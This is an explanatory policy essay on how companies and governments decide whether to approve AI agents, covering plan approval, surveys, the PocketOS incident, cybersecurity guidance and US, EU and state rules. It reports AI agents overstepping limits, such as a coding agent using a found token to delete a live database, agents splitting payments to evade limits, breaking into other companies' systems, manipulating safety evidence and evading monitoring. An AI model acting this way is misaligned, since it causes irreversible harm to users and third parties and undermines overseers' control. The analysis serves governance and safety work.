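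Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI systems can automate research, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Developers could start before then by having people design and run a few of the tests themselves and read the results. Whoever signs off on deployment could also record which parts of the evidence no person has checked.

### Approving a system that nobody can describe in full

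A risk assessor at a company adopting a system usually starts by listing what the system does, then rates the danger of each activity and approves or rejects the list. This works for payroll software, but an agent chooses its own way of doing a task, so nobody can list its activities in advance. Without that list, the assessor may put off the decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a broader barrier to using agents safely, which is that an organisation's governance may not keep pace with the complexity and new risks that arise when agents interact.

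The assessor could instead require someone to approve the agent's plans. Each morning, the invoice agent could submit a plan to pay 100 approved invoices to existing accounts, with the day's total and a list of the suppliers it expects to contact. A clerk would approve the plan, and software would stop any action outside it. The assessor would be approving a procedure with clear limits rather than every action the agent might take. People also seem to read plans more carefully than individual requests, as users of Anthropic's coding agent did.

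Plan approval also has weaknesses. The agent writes the plan before it has read the day's emails, so the plan can't show how the agent will respond to a forged one. If the agent has to change the plan whenever something unexpected happens, the clerk will soon be approving changes as often as they used to approve requests. A vague plan such as "resolve outstanding invoices" permits almost anything. Plan approval is therefore useful only if the software can compare each action with the plan, which requires the plan to specify accounts, amounts and permissions.

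The assessor also needs to know who controls the other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, as on a marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. An assessor should not approve controls that only another organisation can operate. If the invoice company's suppliers also use agents, for example, its assessor can approve limits on the company's own agent but needs an agreement with the suppliers for anything that depends on theirs.

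### A survey on removing human approval

VentureBeat's surveys suggest that adopters became more cautious in the summer of 2026. In August, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they already allow certain changes to production (the live systems a business runs on) based on automated evaluation results alone, or are engineering their systems to allow this within a year. The figure was 75% in July, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026).

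The 56% combines the 32% who already allow such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% who are working towards allowing them. Over the same month, the share who expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy autonomous agents, so the sampling error on the 56% is about nine percentage points either way. Plumb doesn't say how many people answered this question in July, but even with only 30, chance alone would produce a 19-point gap less than 5% of the time. The fall also isn't explained by August's larger share of respondents with the final say over AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), because in July those people were more willing than the rest to remove human review. Among them, the share willing to do so fell from 88% to 61%.

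The two groups of respondents did differ, but this is weak evidence that companies in general changed their policies. Both groups were self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, and they were separate groups, so the survey didn't follow the same companies over time. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is very fast for business software and suggests that the groups differed in ways nobody measured. Surveying the same companies every few months would be much more informative.

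Among respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% reported at least one agent or other language-model feature that passed internal tests and then caused a failure affecting customers within the past year. This finding doesn't depend on the comparison with July. We can't tell from this question how many features passed and worked well, or how serious the failures were. But such failures are a common experience, at least among these companies, and give them a good reason to keep human review.

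### The token that could delete a database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a public post. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor, was working in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It sent the command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. Railway later recovered the data.

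According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. Nobody at the company had decided to let the agent delete the live database. Several smaller decisions together allowed it. Railway issued tokens with very broad powers, someone at PocketOS left one where the agent could read it, and Railway carried out deletions without a delay or a second confirmation.

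Crane had an obvious interest in how people divided the blame among the three companies and the model. The account also quotes the agent's explanation of what it did wrong, but what a model says after the event is poor evidence of why it acted. The permissions are easier to establish and are enough to explain how a mistake in a test environment could reach live data.

Reviewers who asked only what task the agent had would probably have approved its release. They would do better to list every password and token the agent can reach from its computer, then check what each one allows. PocketOS could also have kept a backup under a separate account. Neither precaution requires predicting that an agent will try to solve a password problem by deleting a database.

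### Who gains from saying yes

The people at a developer who decide whether to release a model have strong reasons to approve. A release brings in revenue, and the company can lose its lead if it delays. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments on that scale needs products to sell. If a model does serious harm, much of the loss may fall on customers or strangers, as it did when agents broke into other companies' systems.

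An adopter's incentives are more mixed. Its managers want the savings, but the company usually bears more of the loss when its own agent fails, and it can wait for a better product without losing a technological race. The risk assessor has the least reason to approve. People will ask who approved an agent that lost $5 million, but few will ask who delayed one that would have saved $30,000 a month. So projects can stall even when the risk is acceptable, and an impatient manager may then deploy an agent without asking for approval.

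Developers therefore need someone with the power to refuse a release who doesn't benefit from it, while adopters need assessors who can approve a reasonable risk without fear of blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a written record that could help with both. Before acting, the organisation would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. If something went wrong, reviewers would judge the decision by the evidence available at the time, not by how it turned out. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare judging by outcomes to the case of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

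An adopter's record should also include the cost of waiting. If the invoice company's assessor postponed the agent for three months to get better evidence, the record would show the $90,000 in lost savings and what the company expected to learn. Before asking for the agent's release, the head of accounts would have to record the possible $5 million loss and who would bear it.

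## How governments decide for their own agencies and for others

Governments decide whether their own agencies may let an AI agent assess a benefit claim or pay a supplier. They also decide what a company must do before it releases a model or uses it internally. In 2026, US agencies' advice to users of agents was much stricter than any duty federal law placed on the companies that build agents.

### Advice from six cybersecurity agencies

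On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. This advice conflicts with current practice, since CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, noted that organisations were already building agents into mission-critical systems.

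The guidance describes five kinds of risk, all of which apply to the invoice agent.

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | An example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | A thief uses the agent's password to make payments |
| Design and configuration | The setup is insecure | The software checks permissions only at start-up, so the agent can still pay a supplier the company blocked at noon |
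| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone tricks it | The agent splits a payment to get round a limit |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | A purchasing agent relies on a wrong supplier record |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused a decision | The logs don't show why a bank account changed |

One of the guidance's scenarios involves a similar agent. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and, to save effort, gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, the attacker's actions look like a trusted agent's usual work, so staff take longer to notice. A clean record from this system would be weak evidence of safety, because the worst failures would be the hardest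 to detect.

The agencies don't think current tests can settle whether an agent is safe. They warn that results can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios, and reflect only part of real use, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also think examining each component separately is not enough, so they recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts start with the losses they want to avoid and work out which actions by people or software could cause them, even when every component works as designed.

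The agencies advise organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until tests and standards improve, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The invoice company put containment first when it capped the loss on each run instead of trying to prove that large losses were rare.

"Low-risk" is hard to apply. The agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but nobody has measured the likelihood. An organisation can rely on impact and reversibility instead. Paying invoices is then arguably low-risk if payments are capped and held before release, and high-risk otherwise. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but this adds little protection if the agents are copies of one model and make the same mistakes.

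### What public bodies have to test

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has added a section on agents to the national government's technical standard for AI. The agency asks public bodies to assess both the interactions between agents and the whole system for efficiency, performance, safety, fairness and robustness. They should also define how they will measure success and test the system against adversarial scenarios. Without this evaluation, the agency says, a failure in one agent could reach a live service unnoticed.

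The addendum suggests "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and step in when needed. The six cybersecurity agencies instead want a person to approve every high-impact action beforehand, as Singapore's framework also recommends. A public body can follow both by having people watch reversible actions and approve irreversible ones beforehand. Watching alone is too slow to stop an irreversible action, as OpenAI found when a monitor flagged a run that then continued for hours.

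The White House's budget office set rules for US civilian agencies in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must assess its impact and test it in a way that reflects the results expected in practice. For an agent, that should mean testing whole runs, but the memorandum doesn't explicitly require it, so an agency could score only single answers and still claim to have tested the system. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions, even though they can involve real people.

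An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply with a requirement unless the agency's chief AI officer waives that requirement in writing. The officer may do so if the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The White House has described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the person who can waive a test is also responsible for promoting the technology.

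Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, sorts systems into four levels according to how serious, lasting and reversible their effects are. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have a contingency plan in case the system becomes unavailable. The department's most senior official must approve a system at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve one at the fourth. Unlike Canada's directive, the American memorandum doesn't require more senior approval as decisions become harder to undo.

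Canada's testing requirement suits agents less well. Before launch, a department must test the data and the underlying model for bias and other faults that could make results unfair. Suppose an agent collects an applicant's documents, loses one, and then refuses the claim because the file is incomplete. The refusal is correct given the file, so the model would pass a test of its final judgement. Only a test of the whole run would reveal the lost document.

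### When people can't go elsewhere

When an agent refuses someone's benefit claim, that person can't apply to another government, whereas a supplier that dislikes the invoice company's agent can stop dealing with the company. The person may also be unable to pay the rent while waiting for a correction. Because people can't go elsewhere, a public body doesn't lose customers when its service gets worse, so it misses a sign that would warn a company something was wrong.

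People can usually appeal an agency's refusal, but they need to know the reason for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may act differently when given the same prompt again, so an agency can't reliably reconstruct a decision by rerunning the agent. If several agents contributed, the logs may also be scattered among them. The agency therefore has to save the whole trajectory when the decision is made, including the documents the agent read. If the agency can't explain a refusal from that record, it shouldn't let the agent refuse anyone.

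Appeals also reveal only some mistakes, because many people don't appeal. Suppose an agent decides 500 claims and nobody wins an appeal. If only one in ten of the people it wrongly refuses would appeal and win, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 / (500 × 0.1), or 6%, on the share of decisions that are wrongful refusals. At 2,000 decisions a month, there could be up to 120 wrongful refusals a month. A random check of refused claims would give a much better estimate.

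A successful appeal doesn't help other people affected by the same error if the agency treats each appeal as a separate case. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used ordinary software and not an AI agent, spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and treated any mismatch with the income they had reported as evidence of a debt. The arithmetic was correct, but many people earn more in some weeks than in others, so a mismatch didn't prove that they owed money. A tribunal member rejected the method in several cases in 2017, yet the government kept using it until late 2019. The scheme wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. A public body that uses an agent could avoid this problem by reviewing, after any successful appeal, every decision the agent reached in the same way.

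### Military use

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, are more explicit than the civilian rules about testing the whole system. The directive, last revised substantially in January 2023, requires realistic tests, including against adversaries who adapt, and further tests after the system changes. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive that review for an urgent military need.

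The directive covers weapons but not autonomous cyber operations, so it wouldn't apply to a military version of the agents that broke into outside companies in 2026. An agent that only recommends targets may also fall outside it, although its mistakes could lead to the same deaths.

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He set a goal of having the latest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, which is less time than the invoice company takes to run a pilot with real payments.

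The argument for speed is serious, because people could die if an enemy has better systems. But nobody has measured either of the risks Hegseth was comparing, and which is greater probably depends on the task. A mistake in a summary of a supply report does little damage if someone checks it, while nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong building. Less than four months after Hegseth's strategy, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, helped write the six agencies' advice to put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

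A future defence secretary could relax the directive without asking Congress. The HALO Act, which Senator Schiff's office announced in June (*Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026), would put some safety requirements for AI-assisted lethal strikes into law, including a clear chain of command. It would also restrict the use of AI for mass surveillance within the United States.

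The US and Chinese governments discussed human control of AI when their presidents met in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

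Neither government explained what a person would have to do. An officer who approves hundreds of suggested targets a day is involved in every decision but may have no time to examine any of the targets. In Anthropic's approval experiment, the testers let most of the dangerous commands through. A useful agreement would have to specify how much time and information the person gets, and each country would need some way to check that the other was complying.

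### What companies must do before release, and internally

Laws on advanced AI mostly focus on models that companies offer to outsiders. But Anthropic's staff saw the worst behaviour from Mythos Preview during internal use, before its public announcement. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how the European Union, California and New York treated internal use and release to outsiders under the rules in place in January.

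| | Before or at release | During internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer publishes a transparency report | Large developers assess catastrophic risks and send the state a confidential summary every quarter |
| New York | Almost the same as California | Almost the same, and large developers must also register with the state |
| European Union | The developer gives regulators a detailed report on a model with systemic risk | Regulators mainly receive a general description of the developer's safety procedures |

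None of these rules requires a regulator's approval before release, although the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Published frameworks help outsiders notice when a company breaks its own rules, but they don't help much if those rules are weak.

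California's law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, with an exception for access meant mainly for developing or testing it. This is clearer than the word "publicly" in Anthropic's policy, because giving the model to a few business partners can count. The law is less clear about internal use. Large developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither California nor New York defines "extensively." It could refer to how many staff use the model, how many hours they use it, or how much the company relies on the results.

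In the EU, a company that uses an AI system internally can count as putting it into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that the rules probably cover most internal systems built on a general-purpose model. The rules exempt systems that exist solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think a company could use that exemption for an agent that speeds up commercial product development.

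Timing is a problem everywhere. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, with new training, tools and connections. Each change may be too small to count as material under the company's own criteria, yet by March the system may be able to do far more. The European rules require a new assessment after a material change, but the developer decides which changes are material. A quarterly summary can also miss a model completely, because a model used internally for six weeks before release has a better than even chance of falling between deadlines.

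California and New York ask developers for summaries, not the underlying test results, and have no independent way to verify them. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in both states if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a company can report only the incidents it has noticed, and OpenAI took days to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

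The EU has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets public benefits. These come closer to what an adopter needs because they apply to a particular use rather than a model's general abilities. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, adopters in these areas have to set most of their own release criteria.

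### Voluntary review in Washington

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The process is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

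The White House finalised its testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. In October, Conner called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who had access to the framework. A formally voluntary arrangement can also be a de facto licensing system, since a company may feel unable to refuse a request from a government that can harm it in other ways.

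Keeping some tests secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but keeping the criteria secret is harder to defend. Unless the criteria are public, outsiders can't tell whether a release means that the model passed, that the officials had no concerns they could prove, or that the company went ahead anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

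The government had already shown it could stop a model by other means in June, when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Office of Representative Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law". That law let officials act quickly, but it addressed access to the models rather than their safety.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models but had passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

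| Proposal | Who tests | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company would need approval before every release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |

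The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on internal deployment, because evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. Its regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would have covered the companies that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents broke into.

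It is also the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though just one Republican backs it. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, those measures would have begun in mid-2028, and a company could have released several generations of models before then.

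A separate bill from July would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department could use this power without a test that predicts the failure, but someone would have to notice the emergency while a shutdown could still help. The order also wouldn't stop people from running a model whose weights they had already downloaded.

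The December bills are stronger than the proposals from earlier in the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the original FRONTIER Act left developers to decide whether to release models that posed a serious threat. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, said it included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Both descriptions can be true, since a developer may be free to release a model that an official can later suspend.

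According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the original bill would also have overridden some state laws immediately, while the private organisations meant to check developers would have taken years to establish. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would let the federal government block models and would also override state AI laws. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws.

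Definitions also affect which harms a law reaches. The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counted a developer's own use of a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk. But it defined that risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If 1,000 companies used the same invoice agent and each lost $5 million over a few months because of a shared fault, the total would be $5 billion, but lawyers could argue about whether it came from one incident or a thousand. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft had no single-incident requirement, so it would have been better suited to harm that builds up.

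The same draft didn't require an event to cause actual harm to count as a critical safety incident, so it could have produced more reports of near misses. However, it left out cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, which the state laws include.

### Approval when regulators can't test either

Regulators have no better way than developers to measure rare failures over long runs, but they can still ask for approval powers because they don't share developers' reasons to approve deployment. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged Senate leaders to have the government set binding standards. They wanted mandatory, independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment, because companies can limit voluntary access.

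An approval requirement would also give regulators information they can't get now. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in an earlier federal proposal, under which officials could demand a developer's code, data and model weights. Officials first had to know that the developer had a system worth examining, and they might not know about one used only inside the company. If companies had to apply before using a system internally, regulators would learn about it before an accident or a whistleblower revealed it.

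One objection is that regulators won't have enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has the capacity to enforce it. An understaffed regulator could approve models it has barely examined or leave them waiting for months. Even a 30-day review would take up about half of the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and its successor.

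Supporters of the original FRONTIER Act preferred independent verifiers to fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than laws can. Freedman wanted verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could make testing faster and better, but verifiers might win customers by being lenient, especially if developers choose and pay them.

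A lenient verifier would take a long time to detect from real-world outcomes. If ten of its approved models cause no disaster, up to about a quarter of its approvals could still be wrong, by the same calculation as for ten clean runs of an agent. A government regulator's record would be just as uninformative. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five leading laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private market. Planting known faults in some of the models would show much sooner how many faults the testers miss, whether the testers are public or private.

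Official approval could also create false confidence. An adopter might treat an approved model as safe for payments, even though the regulator had considered only weapons and cyberattacks. A developer might argue in court that approval protects it from liability. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore wants liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules, but notes that this principle is not yet a workable legal standard.

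A badly written law could leave the government with less power than it has now. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated among lawmakers might make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

These objections are strongest against a regulator that approves a model whenever it finds no problem. A regulator could instead approve a model only for certain uses, require limits on its access, and set a date when the approval expires. California already attaches conditions like these to permits for driverless vehicles, even though it cannot prove the vehicles are safe.

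Prior approval is most useful for harms that nobody can limit or reverse, such as those from a model whose weights anyone can download. Where a company can withdraw a model within minutes and compensate the people affected, incident reports, liability and a power to stop the model may work as well with less delay. Agents that a developer uses internally need separate approval before they get access to its code and computers, because they may do damage before release.
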